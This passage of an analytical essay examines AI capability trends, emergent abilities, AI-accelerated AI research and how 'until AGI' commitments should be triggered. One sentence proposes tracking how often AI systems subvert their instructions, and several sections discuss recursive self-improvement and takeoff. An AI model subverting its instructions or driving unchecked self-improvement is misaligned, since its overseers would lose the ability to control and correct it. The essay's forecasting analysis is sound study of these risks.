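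Epoch AI updated the index figures in September 2026 and found 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models.

The April 2024 date seems too early for this account, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Even the late end of the 90 percent range for the bend, 19 August, is before that release. The method probably explains the early date. It required the two lines to meet, so the fit could not show a sudden step, and a step in September would pull the bend to an earlier date. The separate lines from the 2026 update are about 4.7 points apart on the day o1-preview came out, and the later line, extended backwards, crosses the earlier one in early February. A continuous line through the same models would have to bend around then.

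WeirdML showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted its data best. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so reward a model automatically. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check, such as advising a client. If a commitment defines AGI by most cognitive work, its drafters should check how much of that work the index covers before applying the index's trend.

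### Time horizons

METR estimates a time horizon in a few steps. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time), and β is how steeply success falls with each doubling of length. If h is four hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 77 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 percent success is only 48 minutes. A contract therefore has to state a success rate as well as a task length, because a model that fails half of its four-hour tasks is no use for most jobs.

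METR then plots the record horizons on a logarithmic scale and calculates how long they take to double. In March 2025 it found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it published a revised analysis with more tasks, which put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

On this measure, the arrival of reasoning models looks more like the start of faster growth than a jump. The horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024, doubling about every nine months. From o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it doubled about every four months. But o1-preview, the first reasoning model, was only slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI does not count as a reasoning model and which had reached 19 minutes three months earlier. An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook o1-preview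 in October 2024, reaching 30 minutes.

The index and the time horizon agree quite well on how fast capability is growing. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, and at 6 points a year, every ten months. Both measures show the same change in speed, which is stronger evidence than one measure would provide, but they are not fully independent. Both rely on tasks that computers can score, and developers choose what to train for partly based on such tasks.

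The measurement is least reliable for long tasks. METR has to pay skilled people to do each task, so it has few that take more than a working day. The January 2026 version has 31, up from 14. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.8 to 20 hours. The existing tasks could not show whether a model that completes nearly all of them has a horizon of two days or two months. The longest tasks also tend to require more specialised knowledge than the short ones, so the curve reflects difficulty as well as length.

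A reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the same results and found that all four fit equally well. The record to date looks smooth, but the curves' forecasts of when the horizon will reach a distant threshold differ by years. The horizon reaches 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033 if its doubling time stays constant, and between July 2028 and March 2032 if the doubling time keeps shrinking. The reanalysis also disputes METR's horizons at 80 percent success, which it estimates are off by a factor of about ten.

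### Pretraining loss

Developers have a third continuous measure, pretraining loss, which they compute before anyone gives the model a task. In pretraining, a language model reads an enormous amount of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 3.0 when p is 0.05. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average loss per token over a large body of text.

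Companies usually keep these loss figures secret, but OpenAI's chief scientist published some in November 2026 while arguing for shared limits on AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, contends that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training ever better predictors, so the loss measures the underlying progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column of the table converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

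| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

The model behind the first ChatGPT and one that could solve open problems in mathematics differ in loss by ten percentage points. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises what came with each fall in loss: fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open mathematics problems. The next window is a loss 0.06 to 0.08 below that of the mathematics model, about the same as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

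Loss is the most predictable of the three measures. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described forecasting the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It is harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what new capabilities will emerge in the coming window, and that developers may not be testing for them today.

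The acceleration also appears at a different time in the loss series than in the index. Between the releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about a year apart, the loss fell by 0.08. It then fell by 0.15 over roughly the next three years, a slower average rate, while the index's growth sped up. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's losses began to fall much faster only in 2026. One reason for the mismatch is that letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its loss, so the gains from reasoning in 2024 and 2025 would barely appear in this series.

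In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a fall in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, index scores at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best such models did overall (range 35 to 75 percent). If the best models gained 10 points in a year, about 5 of those points would have come without any fall in loss. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a flat loss curve would be poor evidence that capability had stopped growing.

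Loss per token also needs to be corrected when comparing models from different companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

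### Abrupt skills and all-or-nothing scores

The best-known claim that AI skills appear suddenly came from comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples. On short sums and multiplications, for instance, GPT-3 models with up to a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored close to zero, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion.

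Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced the sudden jumps. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also created apparent emergence in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

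To see the arithmetic behind their argument, suppose a task has ten steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing the task correctly is then the success rate per step raised to the tenth power.

| Success per step | Chance of completing all ten steps | Number of steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 3 |
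| 0.90 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 69 |

Raising the success rate of each step from 0.80 to 0.99 is enough to turn a system that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds. The last column helps explain why time horizons can double so regularly. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish, so a steady fall in errors produces exponential growth in the horizon. The calculation assumes that mistakes are never repaired, so real systems can do better than it predicts by noticing and fixing theirs. They can also do worse if they misunderstand a task at the start and get every later step wrong.

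Wei replied in 2023 that the harsh scoring rules are often the ones people care about. Someone who asks for a sum wants the right number, and an answer with most of its digits correct is no use to them. A mathematical proof with one false step also fails, and software meant to break into a computer either gets in or doesn't. Both views matter for a commitment. Whoever has to forecast when the threshold will be crossed should look at success per step, where the approach is visible years ahead, but those who live with the consequences will still experience the jump from 0.35 to 0.90.

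Smoother scoring does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when the researchers gave partial credit. This counts against a strong version of Schaeffer's claim, though it also means forecasters can watch pretraining loss.

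Later researchers have mostly studied whether they can predict a skill before it appears. One method is to train a small model further on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this makes the skill appear at a smaller model size, and that in some cases they could use this shift to predict what a model trained with four times as much computing power would do. This warning is useful but short, because developers increase their training budgets every year.

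Simple extrapolation does worse. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier studies and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend only 39 percent of the time. Small changes to an experiment could alter the whole pattern. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. They trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs learned the skill and others did not, with few in between, and the share that learned it rose gradually with size. A developer that can afford only one large run sees only whether that run learned the skill, so the skill can appear abruptly even though the probability of learning it rose smoothly.

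### Candidate jumps against the trend

OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 are the best candidates for real jumps. Each of Epoch AI's trend lines comes with a range in which the next leading model should fall nine times out of ten, so these candidates can be tested against it. The table compares o1-mini and o1 with the earlier line for ordinary models, and the models of 2026 with the line for reasoning models. The last column shows how long that line would have taken to cover the gap.

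| Model | Index score | Trend on release day | 90% range | Ahead of trend by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.6 | 132.6 | 127–138 | 8 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 134.3 | 129–139 | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 162.0 | 159–167 | Under 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 169 | 165.3 | 162–171 | 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 174 | 167.9 | 164–174 | 5 months |

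Only o1 is clearly outside its range. It can reasonably be called a jump, and it came from a change of method that a trend line through ordinary models could not have predicted. But o1-mini, which used the same idea three months earlier, was still within the range. Someone watching in September 2024 would have seen a strong model and had three months to consider what the next one might do.

GPT-4 scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5, released a year earlier. That is close to the 8 points a year that Epoch AI found for that period, so GPT-4 doesn't count as a jump despite its reputation, although the scores from those years are very uncertain. GPT-4 was unusual in how long it stayed ahead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it led the index for about a year, while the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

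Astra shows how a large step can still be on trend. It beat the June record by 6.5 points, more than any earlier reasoning model had gained over its predecessor. But Epoch AI's data show no new record between June and the start of September, and the trend line had risen more than 3 points by Astra's release. Astra's gain covered that rise and a little more. Measured capability always moves in steps like this because companies release models only once they are finished.

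Fable 5.2 is harder to judge. Its score of 174 is at the very top of the range, and November's statistical revision shifted scores by about a point, so nobody can tell whether it is just inside or just outside. Bogaart and her co-authors at Epoch AI call the score notable but "just one data point". Fable 5.2 and Astra together make a slightly stronger case for another bend. From June to November the record rose by 11.5 points, about twice the trend rate. If the next two or three leading models are also well above the old line, 2026 will look like 2024, when people could establish the change of pace only some months after it began.

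Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 looks more like a jump in one skill. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the index formula would require a gain of 32 points in general capability to raise the score from the previous model's 7.8 percent to Astra's 98.6 percent. Astra had gained about 7. For general progress to explain the result, ARC-AGI-3 would need a slope of about 0.9, more than four times that of ARC-AGI. Scoring by the number of actions may make ARC-AGI-3 unusually steep, and OpenAI may have trained for similar puzzles. The test was also too new to have an earlier trend for comparison. Either way, under a contract tied to the index instead of ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have counted only as a model three months ahead of schedule.

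For a long-term commitment, the faster trend that began in 2024 mattered more than any of these releases. If the trend for ordinary models had continued, the leading score would have reached Astra's 169 in about May 2030. It reached 169 in September 2026, 3.7 years earlier, though no model in the table was more than 16 months ahead of the trend it followed.

### How often other technologies have jumped

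AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for jumps in the history of 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The most extreme was the invention of nuclear weapons. The energy that explosives release per kilogram had risen slowly for centuries, and the first atomic bombs brought thousands of years of progress at the old rate. Another of the ten was the launch of the steamship Great Eastern in 1858, which happened simply because someone decided to build a ship far larger than any before it.

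About a third of the trends contained a jump of this size at some point. That share overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers chose many of the trends after hearing that something dramatic had happened in them. The average trend had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a jump each year. At that rate, the chance of one occurring during a ten-year licence would be about 1 percent.

The earlier AI progress examined in the same study was fairly smooth. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, improved on its predecessors' error rate by less than ten years' worth of progress. No chess program between 1984 and 2018 made a ten-year jump either, though one in 2008 was about four years ahead.

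By this standard, o1's jump of 16 months is tiny. But the standard suits slow technologies better than fast ones. Ten years of progress at the pace before reasoning models would be 64 points on the index, more than the distance from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. A model could transform the economy without a jump that large. Alder and Birch should compare a possible jump with the time they have to react. If Birch gets six months' notice before it loses exclusivity, a model that arrives 16 months early is a serious problem.

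## How gradual progress can have sudden effects

Birch fears an early model because it would lose customers, pricing power and a head start over its rivals. Most commitments tied to AGI likewise use capability as a proxy for a consequence, such as a race between laboratories or mass unemployment. Capability is a poor proxy if the consequence doesn't grow in step with it. A skill that improves smoothly can have almost no effect for years and then a large one within months, because the model has become reliable enough to work unattended, cheaper than a person, or good at AI research itself.

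### Reliability and price

Suppose a firm pays a clerk $5 to process an invoice. A model does it for 10 cents, but each mistake costs $100 to fix. If nobody checks the model's work, the expected cost per invoice is 10 cents plus $100 times the error rate.

| Invoices the model gets right | Expected cost per invoice | Cheaper than a clerk? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20.10 | No |
| 90% | $10.10 | No |
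| 94% | $6.10 | No |
| 96% | $4.10 | Yes |
| 99% | $1.10 | Yes |

The clerks keep their jobs after the improvement from 80 to 90 percent but are replaced after the much smaller one from 94 to 96 percent.

A gradual fall in price can also have sudden effects. Genewein and colleagues cite a 13-fold yearly fall. At that rate, a model that does a job as well as a person but costs 13 times as much would cost the same as the person after a year, though a capability test would record no change.

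However, break-even points differ between firms. With the same clerk and model, a firm that loses $20 per mistake can let the model work unsupervised once it gets 75.5 percent of invoices right, while a firm that loses $10,000 per mistake needs 99.95 percent. If the error rate halves every year, the second firm switches nine years after the first. The total effect is therefore gradual, even though each firm switches abruptly. A sudden effect on the whole economy would require many firms to have similar break-even points, or the error rate to fall much faster.

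In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan attributed much of the delay in useful AI agents to a "capability–reliability gap". He thought developers would most likely close it slowly, through experience in real organisations. Cotra suspected that one or two missing skills explain most of the gap, especially noticing and correcting one's own errors. If she is right, reliability could improve faster, and in many jobs at once, when those skills reach human level.

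### Feedback into AI research

AI that is good at AI research changes how fast AI capability grows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models this feedback loop in a laboratory where AI does all the research. If the AI researchers find a way to run models on less computing power, the laboratory can run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. If they find a way to train models more efficiently, it can train a more capable generation of researchers. Both improvements increase the research effort that goes into the next discovery.

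The next discovery is also harder to find, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose each point on a capability index takes 15 percent more research effort than the last, and the laboratory's computing power and staff stay fixed. If each point adds only 9 percent to effective research effort, each takes about 5.5 percent longer than the one before, and progress slows. If each point adds 20 percent, each takes about 4 percent less time. Starting from one point a month, the laboratory would then gain any number of points, however large, in under 24 months. Some limit, such as a shortage of chips or ideas, would end this acceleration long before then. But a smooth rise from 9 to 20 percent in the effort each point adds could still turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

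Differences between firms don't blur this effect, because a few laboratories do most of the research and everyone receives the resulting models.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of a sudden effect. Before the year's main results, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt what was the hardest mathematics AI could do. His baseline was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than the total for 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

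The count ranks problems by how often papers mention them. AI companies can't improve the figure by choosing easy problems, because they don't control what other people have written about for decades. But mentions measure fame, and a famous problem is not always important or difficult. OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the approximately 4,000 problems the company had posed to a model, or 9 percent, and some of the 372 were only partly solved. The share is higher among the famous hundred, but fame also attracts effort, so the difference may reflect repeated attempts by several companies.

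Progress looks different on other lists of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the October release included 90 apparent proofs of problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), where language models judge importance by comparing problems in pairs. On a site that tracks Paul Erdős's problems, 111 changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of the solutions were years old and had only just been noticed.

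Any such count tends to jump, because an open problem is one that people have failed to solve. Suppose mathematicians can solve everything rated below 100 for difficulty, and a hundred famous open problems are spread evenly between 100 and 200. A model that starts at 80 and gains 10 points a year solves none of them for two years and then ten a year. The count also ignores partial progress. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the important zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced lie on a single line, at one half. In October OpenAI's model proved that none lies beyond 7/8, when nobody had previously excluded more than a sliver of the possible range. That result adds nothing to a count of solved problems, which rises only on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with internal Claude models.

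None of this required an equally large jump in general capability. The best models released in those months were at most five months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's index, although the October model was unreleased and has no public score. Conditions in mathematics were also unusually favourable. A computer can check a formal proof, so a wrong attempt wastes only computing power. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 for each October result. If failures cost the same, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million to try all 4,000 problems. OpenAI also didn't need customers to reorganise their work to produce these results.

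The consequences outside mathematics are much smaller so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he has no doubt some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. A contract that treated solved problems as evidence of economic change would have been badly wrong in 2026. One that used them to detect research ability would have done better. It could avoid disputes over proofs by choosing problems like those in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, where a purpose-built program checks each proposed solution.

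### The economic record

US productivity data showed no sign of an AI revolution in the same months. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

AI is good at writing software and programmers use it heavily, so software is the obvious place to look for an effect. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. A bottleneck could explain the gap between coding activity and releases. If writing code is 36 percent of the work on a release and AI speeds up only that part, by a factor of 2.8, a team can put out 30 percent more releases. Even if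 AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only 56 percent.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that AI barely affects. AI may therefore have begun to hurt young workers in exposed jobs without visibly changing total employment.

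Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) suggests that slow customers don't account for all of the delay. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, though the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The tasks and standards come from a single employer, but the result fits the invoice example because work that scores 82 percent still needs someone to check it.

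### The argument about spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies but were still normal technologies. Their later essay in AI Snake Oil argues that no capability level will bring sudden economic impact, because firms have to develop products around a new technology, train people and reorganise, and governments have to adapt the rules. For earlier general-purpose technologies this took decades. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of under 3 percent a year, and it mattered because that growth lasted so long.

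They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. Developers and customers decide whether an AI can spend money, send orders or run experiments, so a mediocre system with these permissions may do more than a very capable one without them.

Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, agrees about the pace and calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". Lambert attributes this partly to the lack of tangible new goods, and expects the AI revolution to last perhaps a century.

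The best reply is that the most important user of AI may be the company that makes it. Cotra fears that laboratories will apply AI almost entirely to further AI research, so that its effects elsewhere arrive late and all at once. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would then offer no protection, because the systems they eventually adopted would be far more capable than the ones they had declined. She also points out that Narayanan's timetable depends on the most conservative users, while the first explosive consequence could come from a single user, quite possibly a criminal who ignores regulators.

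Narayanan partly agrees. The AI Snake Oil essay concedes that self-improving AI could cause some sudden effects even if wider adoption stays slow, and favours early-warning systems for such AI. It adds that either AGI or self-improvement might exist without the other. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity comes, but still denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. So the disagreement is now largely about what happens inside a few companies. In 2025 Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if records from those companies showed staff rapidly handing broad decisions to AI, and he replied that it would substantially change his views.

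### How far AI speeds up AI research

The closest thing to that evidence is an 11-week investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's researchers reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. The researchers tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 percent of the acceleration, which implies that the pace without it would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

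The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Epoch AI's test of real work suggests that progress on those tasks may not carry over to such work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it.

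Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the result alarming. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. The doubling is measured against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so it comes on top of the faster progress that began in 2024. METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead, and Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

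A controlled experiment produced a similar number for a much narrower question. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot study measured the gain from using a newer model on a single well-defined task, not the total benefit of AI to a laboratory.

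The amount of AI a laboratory uses can be a misleading measure of how fast its research is moving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody has measured a rise in the pace of research anywhere near that large. Sarma and colleagues warn that as discoveries get harder, laboratories may need automation just to keep up their current pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates inputs, such as agent use, from outputs, such as experiments and index scores. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

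The hardest thing to establish is whether the loop can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this would take about 15 percent more research effort for each point on Epoch AI's index, and its rough calculation from the last two years puts the actual figure lower. Such calculations omit how well models choose which experiments to run, which *TasteVal* (2026) tests against human experts. Better choices produce more research from the same computing power, and since GPT-5.2 this benefit has doubled with every 4.6 index points (range 3.1 to 8.8), which is about 16 percent per point. This figure is not directly comparable to the 15 percent threshold because it applies only to experiments that AI directs. *TasteVal* also has to assume that the benefit grows as fast in a frontier laboratory as it does on the test.

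The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that ambiguous goals also slow real research, as does the long wait to find out whether a new algorithm has improved a model. In a pilot survey it describes, forecasters gave an 18 percent chance that the next few years would compress six years of progress into two, even supposing that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that research-related abilities are getting harder to measure. This is a problem for company thresholds for automated research, which depend on such measurements.

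### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this long before anyone could measure it. Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) reasons that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, many people will have built slightly worse ones and put them to profitable use. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, so this scenario is "slow" only compared with a more sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a more abrupt change, in which the economy may look fairly normal until AI crosses some point at which it can improve itself or otherwise pull far ahead.

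Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on few tests, but in 2021 and 2022 both gave odds on AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result only slightly favors Yudkowsky, since both thought it unlikely.

The evidence since then partly supports each view. Measured capability has risen mostly along trends, as Christiano's view implies, but economic growth has not yet begun the climb that he expected to come first. If he is right, growth should rise far above its usual range for years before AI transforms everything, and firms should make a great deal of money from imperfect systems during those years. On Yudkowsky's view, laboratories might automate their research while official productivity growth is still about 2 percent. If Mowshowitz's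 extrapolation held and an economic explosion followed within a year or two, there would be no time for a four-year doubling.

So the unremarkable economic figures of 2026, which support Narayanan against people who expected quick mass unemployment, are not evidence against Yudkowsky's view. The pace of research inside laboratories is a better test of that view, but it is mostly secret.

### What a capability trigger would miss

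Suppose a pledge takes effect when AI can do most office work as well as a competent employee. Its timing would depend on the consequence the people who wrote it had in mind.

| Consequence | What it depends on besides general capability | Likely timing of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses; very large profits | Adoption, competition and law | Too early |
| Faster AI research; attacks on computer systems | A few strong skills | Too late |
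| Replacement of workers after a fall in price | Price at the same capability | May not respond |
| Harm from giving AI more authority | Permissions | May not respond |

Starting too early is the mildest of these failures. A fund for displaced workers that opens five years before they need it wastes some money on administration, but its staff can use the time to prepare. Starting early becomes a serious problem if the pledge expires before workers need the money, or if the promised sum comes from profits that don't exist yet.

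A commitment can fail its purpose if its trigger comes too late. In November 2026, no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, so a pledge based on a similar test would not yet have taken effect. But METR had just estimated that AI was responsible for most of a doubling in one laboratory's pace. A promise to slow down before AI research accelerates would have needed a trigger based on measurements of the research itself.

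A better test of skill would not fix the problems in the last two rows. Suppose Alder cuts its price by 90 percent, and Birch's customers replace half their office staff with a model that scored the same a year ago. Or suppose they let the model approve payments that a manager used to sign. In either case, an "until AGI" clause would treat this year the same as last year.

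## How all-at-once and sliding obligations change behaviour

Alder and Birch could tie their clause to prices or permissions instead of capability, but they would still have to decide how the duty begins. The company that will owe the duty can see the threshold approaching and can often influence the measurement. If the duty starts all at once, the company has a strong reason to do so.

### One duty on two schedules

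Suppose Alder promises to pay up to $100 million a year into a fund for displaced workers, depending on how its best model scores on a capability index. In the all-at-once version, it owes nothing below a score of 150 and $100 million at 150 or above. In the sliding version, it owes $5 million for every point above 140, up to $100 million at 160. The measured score has a standard error of 3, so about two-thirds of measurements fall within 3 points of the true score.

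| True score | All at once: average duty ($m) | Standard deviation | Saved by understating one point | Sliding: average duty ($m) | Standard deviation | Saved by understating one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 5 | 21 | 2.5 | 25 | 14 | 5 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| 155 | 95 | 21 | 4 | 75 | 14 | 5 |

At a true score of 150, both versions cost Alder $50 million on average. But under the all-at-once version, Alder is equally likely to owe nothing or $100 million, while under the sliding version it will usually owe between $35 million and $65 million.

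If Alder makes its model look one point weaker, for instance by putting less effort into the tests, its chance of owing the all-at-once duty drops from 50 to 37 percent. That saves it about $13 million on average, compared with $5 million under the sliding version. The sliding version still gives companies an incentive to understate their scores, but spreads it over a wider range of scores. A company at 145 gains twice as much from understating its score under the sliding version as under the all-at-once version. The all-at-once version creates the stronger incentive only for true scores from about 147 to 154.

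More accurate tests would help only somewhat. If the standard error fell to 1.5, the sliding duty would vary half as much. Under the all-at-once version, however, a company with a true score of exactly 150 would still have a 50% chance of triggering the duty, and understating its score by a point would now save it $25 million. Requiring two independent scores of at least 150 would only move the 50% point to a true score of about 151.6 at the current standard error.

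Sliding helps much less when progress comes in large jumps. Suppose a new model takes Alder from 145 to 158 in one release. Ignoring measurement error, the all-at-once duty rises from 0 to $100 million and the sliding one from $25 million to $90 million, so sliding removes only about a third of the sudden increase. That 13-point jump would be twice GPT-6 Astra's gain over the previous record, a gain that would have raised the sliding duty by at most $32.5 million. Alder could soften larger jumps by spreading the duty over 40 points instead of 20, but it would then start paying at 130.

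### What taxpayers do below a cliff

Economists have good evidence on how people respond to all-at-once obligations because some tax systems contain them. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied Pakistan's income tax using all the personal returns filed for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. In most countries, a higher tax bracket affects only the income above its starting point, but in Pakistan, crossing into a higher bracket raised the rate on a person's whole income. For the self-employed, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so earning one more rupee could add about 7,500 rupees in tax.

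Returns piled up just below these lines and thinned out just above them. Because the lines were at round numbers, Kleven and Waseem had to allow for people's habit of reporting round numbers. Among self-employed people who didn't round, the excess below most of the higher lines was 16 to 44 times the number of returns expected in one narrow band of income.

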